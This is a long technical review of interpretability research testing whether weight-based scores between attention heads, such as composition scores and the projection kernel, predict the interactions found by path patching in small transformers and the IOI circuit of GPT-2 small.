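The comparison didn't include an ablation. It judged the scores by whether they linked previous-token heads to induction heads, which is reasonable given what is known about induction but can't establish which pairs the model uses. For example, the weaker induction head had a small kernel with both previous-token heads, although it must get information about preceding tokens from somewhere. It might rely on another first-layer head, such as one that attends to several recent tokens, or it might use one of the two previous-token heads through too few directions to produce a large kernel. Singh and colleagues' test, with one active head in each layer, could distinguish these explanations.

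### Why agreement is easiest here

A two-layer attention-only model removes most of the reasons for weight-based scores and interventions to disagree. Nothing lies between the two layers, so a first-layer head can affect a second-layer head only directly. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 9 have 72 other heads and seven MLPs between them, any of which could pass on a signal or cancel it. A two-layer model also has few pairs to search. Singh and colleagues had 64, while GPT-2 small has 9,504, so a false alarm rate that is tolerable with 64 pairs would produce far more false links than true ones in GPT-2 small.

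Induction also suits the weight scores, which do not account for the sender's attention or the vectors it reads. Both vary little here. A previous-token head attends to nearly the same relative position every time, as the 99 per cent result confirms, and in the first layer the vectors it reads are little more than token embeddings. The matrix product therefore largely determines what passes between the heads. The channel is probably also wide, which suits the ordinary composition score.

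Finally, the model uses this link on many kinds of input. Names, phrases and whole passages recur in ordinary text, so an ablation averaged over such text is likely to show an effect. A link that matters only in one kind of sentence could have an equally high score and still appear useless until someone tested it on prompts of that kind.

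## GPT-2 small: can weight scores recover a circuit found by path patching?

GPT-2 small is a harder test than a two-layer model, partly because true links are so rare. Suppose that every sender in the IOI circuit feeds every receiver in the class that it is supposed to reach. The circuit then has 48 edges between heads:

- 8 from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads
- 16 from duplicate token and induction heads to the values of inhibition heads
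- 12 from the three loosely classed heads to the keys of inhibition heads
- 12 from inhibition heads to the queries of name movers

The circuit contains 48 of the 28,512 edges. A random ranking would place at least one circuit edge in its top 100 about one time in six.

Even this list is only an approximate answer key. Wang and colleagues patched the receivers in each class together, so some of the 48 edges may have no effect, and the circuit leaves out some heads that can do the task. A weight score that predicts functional interactions should still rank many of the 48 edges near the top.

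### Scoring one component at a time

Merullo and colleagues found the ordinary composition score too noisy to pass this test, but the decomposed score showed the link from the inhibition heads to name mover 9.9 much more clearly. Head 8.6 and the other three inhibition heads each have one component that composes with 9.9 far more strongly than the head's other components do.

To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues edited the weights and measured what they call the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". The score averages about 0.7 in the unedited model. Deleting one head's top component usually lowers it by 7 to 14 per cent. That drop is modest, but the edit removes only one of the 64 components in one of four heads with similar functions.

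The opposite edit is more informative. Merullo and colleagues kept a single component in each inhibition head and deleted the other 63.

| Components kept in each inhibition head | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All 64 | 0.7 |
| The one that composes most strongly with 9.9 | 0.3 |
| The one with the largest singular value | 0.04 |

The components with the highest composition scores preserve about 43 per cent of the effect, compared with 6 per cent for the largest components. The composition score therefore contains information about a component's function that its size does not.

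Head 7.3 is harder to explain because deleting the top component has little effect, yet path patching shows that the head as a whole affects the name movers' queries. Its signal may travel through other components, or the other inhibition heads may make up for the loss.

Merullo and colleagues also replaced the whole output of an inhibition head with a multiple of its top component's output direction, using 100 prompts in which "Mary" comes first and 100 in which "John" does. With head 8.10, a multiple of one sign made head 9.9 attend less to the first name, and a multiple of the other sign made it attend less to the second, whichever name was correct. Components of randomly chosen heads had no such effect. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the inhibition heads mainly send information about position. The direction came from the weights, so the experiment did not depend on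 anything the head took from the prompt.

Swapping only the signals along these directions between matched prompts also affected the model's answer. Merullo and colleagues found that the logit difference fell by 97.5 per cent and that the model switched to the other name in 35 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues (2024) had used gradients to find the best single direction for the same purpose. Their direction reduced the logit difference by 111.5 per cent, which means that the model preferred the wrong name on average, and the model switched names in 45.1 per cent of cases. The directions read from the weights came fairly close to the effect of one optimised for the task.

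The inhibition components also influence name mover 9.9 outside the IOI task. In one test, the model reads a list of objects to buy, then a reordered list with one object missing, and has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied the strength of three inhibition components and found that different combinations made 9.9 attend to different positions in the first list. Choosing the combination that suited the correct position raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64 to 86 per cent. Because this choice required knowing the answer, the result is evidence that the components can control the name mover, not a practical way to improve accuracy.

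For value composition, Merullo and colleagues tested the two components of duplicate token head 3.0 that score highly with inhibition component 7.9.6. On long sequences of random tokens, the components' directions separate repeated tokens from new ones quite well. Adding combinations of these directions to the residual stream at either name changes which name 9.9 avoids. But a vector added to the stream can reach every later head, so this experiment supports the channel's proposed function but does not isolate the edge from 3.0 to 7.9.

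Merullo and colleagues found no component that stood out in their example of key composition, from head 4.11 to head 5.5, so they concentrated on the other two kinds of link. Their success with heads 9.9 and 7.9 therefore applies to the narrow channels in the circuit.

### Recovering the circuit "without running the model"

Merullo and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that almost the full IOI circuit can be found from the weights. They base it on a search around component 7.9.6, in which they scored earlier heads by how strongly they compose into it and later heads by how strongly it composes into them. In the resulting diagrams, heads from the published circuit stand out more than when the scores use whole heads.

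Merullo and colleagues judged by eye whether the weight scores recovered the circuit. They set no threshold and did not count how many heads outside the circuit scored as highly as those inside it. They describe their results on circuit discovery as preliminary, which seems right.

The starting point matters even more. Computing the scores required no text, but the choice of 7.9.6 relied on path patching, which uses text and had already identified 7.9 as an inhibition head. Component 7.9.6 does not stand out by size among GPT-2 small's 9,216 OV components, so a search without this knowledge would need another rule for choosing where to begin and which high scores to follow.

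Starting from the name mover, head 9.9, instead gives mixed results. When Merullo and colleagues looked for components that compose with 9.9's queries, they found outliers in heads 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3, all outside the IOI circuit. These links may be real and serve some other purpose, but a researcher who knew only about 9.9 could not have told from the scores which senders matter for the IOI task.

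In a second model, Pythia 160M, Merullo and colleagues also started with path patching, which pointed to an inhibition head, 6.6, that affects a name mover, 9.5. They then found that a single component, 6.6.2, dominates the composition score between the two. From the weights, they also identified a possible new link, from an induction head to 6.6.2, which they left for others to test. The evidence therefore supports the more limited claim that once an experiment has identified one important component, the weights can narrow the search for the heads it communicates with.

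### Testing the projection kernel on labelled heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues carried out a more systematic test. They labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as relevant, ranked all 9,504 pairs by each score, and measured how well the ranking picked out the labelled heads. Their measure is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve:

1. Go down the ranked list of pairs and collect the heads that appear in them.
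2. At each point, compute precision, the share of collected heads that have a label, and recall, the share of all 36 labelled heads collected so far.
3. Average the precision over all levels of recall.

For example, if the first two pairs contain four different heads and three of them are labelled, the precision is 75 per cent and the recall is 3/36, or 8 per cent. A perfect ranking has a PR-AUC of 1, and a random one has about 0.25 because a quarter of the heads are labelled.

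The table gives the results for GPT-2 small and the averages for two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. The simplified composition score uses only the sender's output matrix and the receiver's query, key or value matrix, as Singh and colleagues did in their two-layer network.

| Measure | GPT-2 query | GPT-2 key | GPT-2 value | GPT-2 average | BLOOM average | Qwen2 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
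| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simplified composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

The projection kernel has the highest average in all three models. The composition score's average of 0.265 in GPT-2 small is close to chance, which supports Merullo and colleagues' impression that the undecomposed score is too noisy to use. The averages can't be compared directly across models, because the chance level depends on the share of heads with labels.

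Some of the kernel's advantage comes from leaving out half of the weights, which has little to do with comparing subspaces. The simplified composition score also leaves out half of the weights, and this alone closes 29 per cent of the gap in GPT-2 small, 65 per cent in BLOOM and 52 per cent in Qwen2. The rest of the gap comes from ignoring the singular values. Qwen2 also rotates its queries and keys to encode position, which puts the full composition score at a disadvantage.

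More seriously, the test rewards finding labelled heads even when the edges between them are wrong. A ranking could pair every sender in the circuit with the wrong receiver and still get a high PR-AUC.

The last two rows of the table show how much this matters. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the dot products among the columns of one head's matrix with those among the columns of the other's. Procrustes similarity rotates one matrix to fit the other as closely as possible before comparing them. Randomly rotating all of one head's directions in the residual stream would destroy any channel between the two heads but would not change either score. The scores therefore contain no information about whether the sender writes where the receiver reads. Yet in GPT-2 small, both beat the composition score, and on value edges they also beat the projection kernel.

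They probably do well because many of the labelled heads are in the late layers. Yamagiwa and colleagues observe that the top pairs on both measures are concentrated there. Layers 10 and 11 contain a sixth of GPT-2 small's heads but 10 of the 36 labelled ones. Ranking heads from the last layer to the first would give a PR-AUC of about 0.33, well above the composition score's 0.265. The kernel's 0.395 improves on this baseline, but by less than it improves on the composition score.

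The other two models provide better evidence for the kernel, because there it far outperforms the two measures that ignore direction. This suggests that subspace overlap contributes something beyond the matrices' general resemblance.

The labels also cover more than the IOI circuit. Of the 36 labeled heads, 22 belong to the 26-head circuit. Yamagiwa and colleagues added 12 others, nearly all previous-token and induction heads, based on their attention to repeated random tokens, and took the remaining two from a diagram by Wang and colleagues. The test therefore partly measures whether a score picks out previous-token and induction heads in general. This is a reasonable test of a score that does not depend on any text, but path patching has not shown that the added heads matter for the IOI task.

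Yamagiwa and colleagues also asked whether heads in the same class use similar subspaces. For each pair of heads, they compared the query, key, value and output matrices separately, and counted the pair as positive if both heads belonged to the same class. Positive pairs are rare, with the six induction heads forming only 15 of 10,296 pairs. The projection kernel had an average PR-AUC of 0.047, compared with 0.013 for the composition score. It did best on the keys of induction heads, at 0.685, but reached only 0.008 on the keys of inhibition heads. Induction heads evidently read their keys from similar directions, so a sender that overlaps with one of them is likely to overlap with others. In such cases, a weight score may identify the class that a sender feeds more reliably than the particular head.

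### Edges found and missed

Examining the top-ranked edges comes closer to testing links between heads. For each measure, Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the top 20 edges of each type (query, key and value). Of the kernel's 60 edges, 18 connect two labelled heads. The composition score has only 3, and random selection would give between 3 and 4. Folding the layer normalisation into the weights, which should suit the composition score better, reduces its count to 0 and the kernel's to 17. The kernel's count should still be read with caution, because Linear CKA has 22 such edges and Procrustes similarity has 19. It would be more useful to check whether the edges match the links that Wang and colleagues found.

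| Link in the IOI circuit | Receiver input | Decomposed composition score | Projection kernel, top 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token to induction | Keys | No outlying component from 4.11 to 5.5 | Present, including edges from 4.11 |
| Duplicate token to inhibition | Values | Two outlying components from 3.0 to 7.9 | Absent |
| Induction to inhibition | Values | Strong link reported in Pythia 160M | Absent |
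| Inhibition to name mover | Queries | One dominant component in each sender to 9.9 | 8.10 to 9.6 |

The kernel clearly succeeds on the edge from 8.10 to 9.6, since path patching had identified both heads and the input that connects them. The kernel is also high for the edges from 8.10 to two backup name movers, 10.1 and 10.6. None of these three edges appears in the corresponding diagram for the composition score. However, 8.10 to 9.6 is only one of 12 possible edges from inhibition heads to name movers, and Yamagiwa and colleagues do not report any from the other inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6.

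The edges from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads are a weaker success than they first appear, because head 4.11 has a high kernel with the keys of many later heads, not just induction heads. Its overlap with the induction heads is consistent with the circuit, but the kernel does little to distinguish them from the other later heads.

The weight scores fail most clearly to recover the inputs to the inhibition heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the edges from duplicate token and induction heads to the inhibition heads' keys are missing, even when they extend the diagram to the top 30 edges of each type. But Wang and colleagues found that duplicate token and induction heads influence the inhibition heads mainly through the inhibition heads' values. The four heads with significant effects on the values are duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9.

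The keys play a secondary role. Three loosely classed heads help the model through the keys, but none of them is on Yamagiwa and colleagues' list of labelled heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also affect the keys, but their signal there works against the correct answer, so a missing key edge from 3.0 is not the main problem.

The main problem is that the value edges are absent too. The only value edge in the kernel's top 20 that connects two labelled heads runs from name mover 10.0 to 11.3, and it is unrelated to detecting a repeated name. The kernel misses the whole middle stage of the circuit, in which information about the repetition reaches the inhibition heads. By contrast, UNPACK, which also uses activations, found the expected heads among the inputs to the inhibition heads' values on nearly every prompt.

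The two weight scores fail on different pairs of heads, perhaps because some pairs communicate through more directions than others. Merullo and colleagues found that head 3.0 communicates with 7.9 mainly through two components. If two 64-dimensional subspaces share two directions exactly and are otherwise random, their projection kernel is about 7.0, compared with 5.3 for fully random subspaces. Such a pair is unlikely to rank in the top 20 of 9,504 pairs. The link from 4.11 to the induction heads probably uses many directions, which raises the kernel without making any one component stand out.

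This explanation does not fit every case. A single shared direction adds less than 1 to the kernel, so 8.10 and 9.6 probably overlap in many more directions than the one that dominates 8.10's composition with 9.9. Nobody has shown whether the model uses this extra overlap.

Using both scores would recover more of the circuit but also produce more false positives. The comparison in the table also favors the decomposed score, because Merullo and colleagues chose their examples from the published circuit, whereas Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked every pair.

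### Comparing scores with measured effects

A direct test would be to path patch every edge and correlate the effects with the weight scores. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, although the model is small enough to make it feasible. Unlike a list of successful examples, the test would show how often an edge with a high score has no effect. It would also need to cover more than one task.

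*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) makes a partial comparison in another setting. It examines a few attention heads that determine a model's answer and scores how well earlier heads' outputs align with the direction these heads read through their keys. Unlike the ordinary composition score, this score includes an estimate of how the intervening layers transform the signal. Patching has the largest effects several layers before the deciding heads, and alignment is higher in the same broad groups of layers. This is encouraging, but a score could pick out the right group of layers without identifying the right heads within it.

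The closest approach to a correlation over pairs comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They vary the strength of a sender's signal gradually instead of removing it. At a strength of 1 the signal has its normal value, at −1 it has its value from a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. At each strength, they measure how much a later unit contributes to the model's answer. They found that this contribution, E, changes almost linearly with the strength, λ:

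$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma \lambda$$

The slope γ measures how strongly the later unit responds to the sender, and the constant b is the later unit's contribution when λ is 0. The later unit passes on the sender's signal if γ is positive and counteracts it if γ is negative.

Ahmad and colleagues then compared the size of the slope with a score computed from the weights alone. In the main experiment, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true. The senders were one or two MLP neurons that together accounted for about half of each model's preference for the right answer. The weight score was the cosine similarity between the direction a sender writes and the directions a later unit reads, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Across 81 later units, mostly individual neurons and singular directions, its rank correlation with the size of the slope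 was 0.73. The correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 in the individual models.

This is good evidence that alignment in the weights can predict the strength of a causal link, but it is less clear how specific the prediction is. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units for output weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the sample leaves out most of the unrelated units that could produce false alarms. The weight score also correlates about as strongly with each unit's effect in the unaltered model. It may therefore partly reflect a unit's importance for the task, regardless of which sender the unit receives input from.

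A similar test on the IOI circuit used the name movers as senders and ten later heads as receivers. Alignment with the receivers' queries had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured slopes. For keys and values, the correlations were −0.25 and −0.26, which are indistinguishable from zero with only ten heads.

The difference between the three inputs makes sense given where the signals are. The name movers write at the last token, where the later heads also form their queries. Those heads' keys and values come mostly from earlier tokens, such as "Mary", where the name movers have not written the same signal. A sender may therefore align well with a receiver's keys and still have no effect through them, because its signal is at the wrong position. The weights do not show where each signal is written, so it would have been hard to pick out Ahmad and colleagues' result for queries from the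 three sets of scores without running the model.

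## Why a weight score can miss or overstate an interaction

The position where a sender writes its signal is one of several factors that a weight score leaves out. Most of them appear in the sender's key-side contribution to the receiver's attention score:

$$\frac{1}{8} \sum_t A_1(s,t)\; x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_t$$

A weight score uses only the matrix product in the middle. The sender's attention and the two vectors change with the text, so the same pair of heads can interact strongly on one text and hardly at all on another.

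### The same weights with different inputs

Suppose that the matrix product is abᵀ, where a and b are directions of length one, so the heads share a single channel with a gain of 1. The query vector has a component of 6 along a. The sender gives an attention weight of 0.9 to a token whose vector has a component of 4 along b, and nothing else it attends to has any. The sender then adds

$$\frac{0.9 \times 4 \times 6}{8} = 2.7$$

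to the receiver's score, which multiplies the odds of attending to this position rather than a rival by e^2.7, or about 15. If the token's component is 0.1 instead of 4, the sender adds 0.07 and multiplies the odds by 1.07. The composition score is the same in both cases because the weights are the same.

The table changes one thing at a time, starting from the first case. None of the changes affects the composition score.

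| Change | Net effect on the score | Odds against a rival multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.7 | 15 |
| The token's component is 0.1 instead of 4 | +0.07 | 1.07 |
| The sender's attention is 0.1 instead of 0.9 | +0.3 | 1.35 |
| The query's component is −6 instead of 6 | −2.7 | 0.07 |
| The receiver's layer normalisation divides by 3 instead of 1 | +0.9 | 2.5 |
| The rival position gets the same signal | +2.7 | 1 |
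| Another head contributes −2 at the same position | +0.7 | 2 |

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A passage about a trip to Zambia later mentions Ivory Coast. At "Ivory", one head gives an attention weight of 0.87 to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". This makes sense only because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian non-profit organisation, and written features for Zambia at "a". The later head tends to link a place with something that doesn't belong with it, so it attends from Ivory Coast to the Zambian features.

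When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell to 0.08. The word "a" comes before the replaced words, so its key was identical in both runs. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. Luger and colleagues identified the sender from what it attends to and writes but don't report removing its signal, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

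A single score can also cover several unrelated functions. Another head in the same model links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of a long word, and successive line breaks. A high score between this head and a later one would not show which of these behaviours the later head relies on. Scoring each component separately might help, but only if the behaviours use different components.

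Two heads that interact on many kinds of text may not exchange the same signal each time. Franco and colleagues traced a multilingual model, mGPT, on IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used many of the same components in all four languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. The circuits for Spanish and Portuguese overlapped more than those for other languages.

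### Softmax, layer normalisation and position

The softmax ignores anything that a sender adds equally at all positions, and it limits the effect of a signal on attention weights that are already near 0 or 1. Even a large shift in attention may leave the receiver's output unchanged. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* derives what happens when one contribution to an attention score disappears. If the contribution is z and the position has an attention weight of A, the head's output changes by

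$$-\,\frac{A\,(1-e^{-z})}{1-A\,(1-e^{-z})}\;(v^* - \bar v)$$

Here v* is what the head would write if it attended only to that position, and v̄ is what it actually writes. If the head would copy the same information from every position, v* − v̄ is zero and the shift in attention has no effect. A query or key composition score includes neither the attention weight nor what the receiver copies.

Layer normalisation rescales the sender's signal before it reaches the receiver. If an unrelated component writes a long vector at the same position, layer normalisation divides by a larger number, so the sender's signal shrinks even though its output hasn't changed.

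Models that rotate queries and keys to encode position add another factor. Franco and colleagues write their attention scores with a rotation R between the query and key matrices:

$$\text{score}(q,s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}}\; x_q^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top}\, R(q-s)\, W_K\, x_s$$

The rotation turns each pair of entries by an angle proportional to the distance between the tokens. If the channel in the example uses a pair that turns by one radian per token, and the query and key line up at distance zero, the contribution is 2.7 at distance zero, 1.5 at one token, −1.1 at two and −2.7 at three. The same link therefore increases attention to a token at some distances and reduces it at others. Other pairs turn thousands of times more slowly, so the contribution of a channel that uses them would hardly change over hundreds of tokens.

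One could compute a separate score for each distance, but would then need to know which distances matter. Value composition does not have this problem because these models do not rotate the values.

### Signals that depend on other components

Two heads can interact through an MLP even if the product of their weight matrices is zero. Franco and colleagues found a possible example in Gemma-2 2B, which correctly completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Head 16.3 brings information about "capital" to the last token, "is". The MLP in layer 17 then adds a signal there that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas", and head 18.5 moves "Austin" to the last token. Head 16.3 may well supply the information that the MLP uses, but the tracing method does not follow signals back through MLPs, so the trace does not confirm this. If head 16.3 does supply it, then it affects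 where head 18.5 attends through the MLP, and no product of the two heads' weight matrices captures that effect.

A weight score can also overstate an interaction, because a strong direct connection between two heads may have little effect compared with the computation in the layers between them. Yamagiwa and colleagues observe that the composition score is often high for heads in distant layers of GPT-2 small, such as value links from layer 1 to layer 11. Two such heads have 108 other heads and ten MLPs between them. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that their projection kernel also ignores the MLPs.

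A weight score can also overstate an input's effect when another input cancels it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a learned feature that responds to line breaks in code. The feature's largest positive direct weights come from the token's position in the text, but information about position also reaches it through the attention heads. These two inputs almost cancel: when one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993 on average. Their sum supplies at most about 30 per cent of what the feature needs to become active, although the direct weights alone suggest that position determines when it is active.

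The feature depends on attention-head signals that indicate code. These signals are about as strong at other whitespace tokens as at line breaks, but negative direct weights from the other whitespace tokens keep the feature from responding at those tokens. Someone who looked only at the largest positive weights would misunderstand how the feature works.

A norm has no sign, so a link with a high composition score may draw attention towards a token or away from it. A single component of inhibition head 8.10 can do either, depending on the sign of the value it carries. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the head that links places with things that don't belong reverses a similarity. Before the head's query and key matrices act, the vectors for a country and its own cities have a mean cosine of 0.17. Afterwards, the mean cosine between the country's query and those cities' keys is −0.47. Luger and colleagues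 tested 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country when one is foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. The strength of the match would not have revealed that the head draws attention away from the country's own cities.

Finally, one head's effect on another can depend on a third. In the IOI prompts where four heads mark the right name as the second of a pair, Franco and colleagues found that head 8.6 writes the same signal at the last token. Name mover 9.9 attends to the name because the two signals match, so head 8.6's effect on the name mover depends partly on what those four heads write.

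*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measures this kind of dependence by comparing the effect of removing two heads together with the effects of removing each alone. It tests all 36 pairs in the IOI circuit that combine an inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. In every pair, removing one head reduced the effect of removing the other. This makes sense if the inhibition heads pass on information that the earlier heads supply.

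The negative name movers also depend on the inhibition heads. Removing head 8.6 halved the harm they do to task performance, from 1.25 to 0.62 for head 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for head 11.10. A high weight score between 8.6 and 10.7 might suggest a connection, but it could not show that half of 10.7's harmful effect depends on 8.6.

### The link from 8.3 to 9.9

A high weight score can be hard to interpret. In the screening by Merullo and colleagues, 8.3.0, the largest component of head 8.3, scored higher with name mover 9.9 than any component of the known inhibition heads did. However, removing 8.3.0 lowered the inhibition score on IOI prompts by less than 0.01, while removing the top component of most inhibition heads lowered it by about 0.05 to 0.1.

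When Merullo and colleagues replaced head 8.3's whole output on IOI prompts with multiples of the component's output direction, the inhibition score still changed, as expected from the weights. But the sign of the multiple did not determine which name the name mover head 9.9 avoided, although it does with the inhibition heads. Head 9.9 can evidently respond to this direction, but on ordinary IOI prompts head 8.3 sends little along it that matters.

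Merullo and colleagues first checked whether head 8.3 copies words, as name movers do. They translated its output into a prediction and compared the top predicted word with the word the head had attended to. The two never matched for head 8.3 but always matched for head 9.9.

In 84 pairs of short texts, head 8.3 gave about 35 per cent of its attention to nouns that suited the verb and 5 per cent to nouns that did not. For example, after "I see the pork", "I am eating" suits the noun and "I am drinking" does not.

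This result concerns only the sender. Only the steering experiment tested the link itself. Adding a multiple of 8.3.0's output direction raised 9.9's attention from 9 to 12 per cent on average, but the effect was inconsistent. Merullo and colleagues suggest that multi-token phrases may partly explain the inconsistency. In "the corridor", for example, head 8.3 attends to "corridor", but a head that copies the whole phrase has to start with "the".

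The test has other weaknesses. A vector added to the stream can affect every later head, so the change in head 9.9 may be partly indirect. The multiple, −1,000, is also very large; Merullo and colleagues used multiples between −100 and 100 when they varied the inhibition components in their list task. A much longer vector increases the divisor in layer normalisation and so weakens every other signal at that position.

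One explanation is that the model uses this link on other inputs, perhaps to help the name mover choose words that suit the context. The head's preference for suitable nouns supports this, as does the fact that 8.3.0 is its largest component. The inhibition heads are also active outside the IOI task, for instance in lists such as "serotonin, dopamine, and", where the next word should not repeat an earlier one. An experiment limited to a different task could have missed their role.

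The other explanation is that the two heads' directions overlap but the model doesn't use the overlap. Other receivers might use the signal that head 8.3 writes, while head 9.9 reads the same direction for signals from other senders. The evidence doesn't rule this out, because no experiment has removed 8.3's signal from 9.9's query on text where 8.3 is active.

The explanation that the model uses the link on other inputs seems somewhat more likely, but the evidence for it is mainly what head 8.3 does, rather than any measured effect on head 9.9. Path patching the edge on the verb-and-noun sentences would test this directly. If the link matters, replacing the signal from "eating" with the one from "drinking" should make 9.9 attend less to "pork".

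### Interference between weights

Superposition is a general reason to expect some strong connections that the model does not use. A model can represent many more features than its residual stream has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. The weights that connect one pair of features then unavoidably connect others too. Researchers call these unwanted connections interference weights.

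Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrated this in small networks that pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. They identified useful weights by removing each weight in turn and measuring the change in the loss. When they trained two networks from different random starting points, the useful weights were consistently positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex version, many interference weights were as large as useful ones, so ignoring small weights would not have removed all the interference.

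*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* extends this to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on text. Anthropic's researchers rewrote its computation as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. They measured each connection's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the loss on average.

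For example, the model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect of this weight makes the predictions worse. The weight does little harm because other signals easily outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

The size of a weight is an unreliable guide to what the model uses, though large weights are not always misleading. The largest weights from a feature that responds to Chinese text favour the parts of Chinese characters, which is helpful. But the largest weights from a feature that responds mainly to French word endings favour Arabic script.

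The researchers also tested this across the whole model. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.4. Removing connections in order of size raised the loss far more at every stage. Almost all of the most effective connections were helpful, and the best had effects at least ten times as large as those of any harmful connection. But moderately effective connections included both helpful and harmful ones, so a measured effect on the output does not prove that a connection is useful.

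Interference should also affect composition scores, because they too come from multiplying matrices that share a crowded residual stream. But these results can't be used to estimate how many high composition scores in GPT-2 small are due to interference. A one-layer model has no earlier and later heads to compare, and the researchers measured connections between individual tokens and features rather than whole heads. A composition score also weights all input directions equally, including combinations that may never occur in text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

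Interference can change a model's output, and a link that does so is a functional interaction even if it makes the model worse. A high weight score may therefore belong to a link that helps the model, harms it or makes no measurable difference.

### Features spread over several heads

Scoring pairs of heads assumes that each head is a sensible unit, but heads may be in superposition, with one function split among several heads and each head handling parts of several functions.

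Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for this in an 18-layer transformer in *Progress on Attention* (2025). They trained a simplified replacement for an attention layer. The replacement moves 100,000 learned features between positions, and each feature can use its own combination of the attention patterns of the layer's heads. A second version, in which each feature could use only one head, usually needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer equally well. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

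Jermyn and colleagues found similar evidence across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed only about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained separately. The researchers describe all these results as preliminary. Using fewer active features is also only indirect evidence of how the model computes, because they did not test the features by altering them in the original model.

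*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* provides support from a different method. Unlike the work on learned features, it divides the weights of a four-layer language model into simple parts and uses ablation to decide which parts matter. The parts are trained so that as few as possible are necessary on any input. The researchers tested whether the other parts could be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. In the attention layers, they found parts with specialised functions that span several heads.

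A pairwise score can miss a signal that is spread over several senders, even when the receiver depends on it. Nine heads that each add 0.3 to an attention score have the same combined effect as one head that adds 2.7, yet all nine pairs may have unremarkable scores. Examining each component separately can reveal a narrow channel that the rest of one head's weights dilute, but it would not combine the signals from nine heads.

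Scoring groups of heads would be a natural fix, but a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 108 possible senders, which form about 5.4 million groups of four. The weights also don't determine whether a group's signals add up or cancel, because that depends on what each head copies from the text.

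## When an intervention can miss or misattribute an interaction

Running the model shows whether the signals from several heads add up or cancel on a given text. However, two heads may interact even if patching the edge between them has no effect. A large effect can mislead too, because an intervention can make the model do something it doesn't normally do.

### Counterfactual prompts that carry the same signal

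Path patching can detect only signals that differ between the clean and counterfactual prompts. Suppose a researcher replaces John and Mary in an IOI prompt with Tom and Alice, keeping the names in the same order. The inhibition heads mainly signal the position of the repeated name, which is the same in both prompts.

Wang and colleagues' experiments on the inhibition heads suggest that this test would miss most of the effect. Inserting information about a random name, with the position information unchanged, lowered the logit difference by 1.10, while reversing both kinds of information lowered it by 6.71. The researcher would therefore detect about a sixth of the possible effect, and could easily overlook a single head's share.

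To check for this problem before interpreting a null result on a query edge, a researcher can calculate from the weights and saved activations how much the patch changes the receiver's score at each position. If the change is about the same at every position, the patch can't have changed the receiver's attention much, and the null result shows only that these prompts don't test the edge. A different counterfactual might test it. For instance, reversing the order of the names tests position information, while using a sentence that doesn't call for a name tests whether the sender helps the model predict what kind of word comes next.

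### Backup heads and self-repair

Later heads can hide the effect of an intervention by compensating for it, which researchers call self-repair. The backup name movers, for example, hid most of the effect when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers. McGrath and colleagues (2023) showed that such compensation can make patching miss important components in large language models, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

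Backup heads can also hide the effect of a single edge. Path patching the edge from 8.10 to 9.9, a name mover, changes 9.9's query and lets everything after 9.9 respond. Six of the eight backup name movers are in layers 10 and 11, so they can react to the change in 9.9's output. If 9.9's direct contribution to the logit difference fell by 1 and the backup heads added 0.9, the measured effect would be only 0.1. Measuring the receiver's attention as well, or freezing the later heads, avoids this problem. An edge that changes the receiver's attention is a functional interaction even if the model's answer stays the same.

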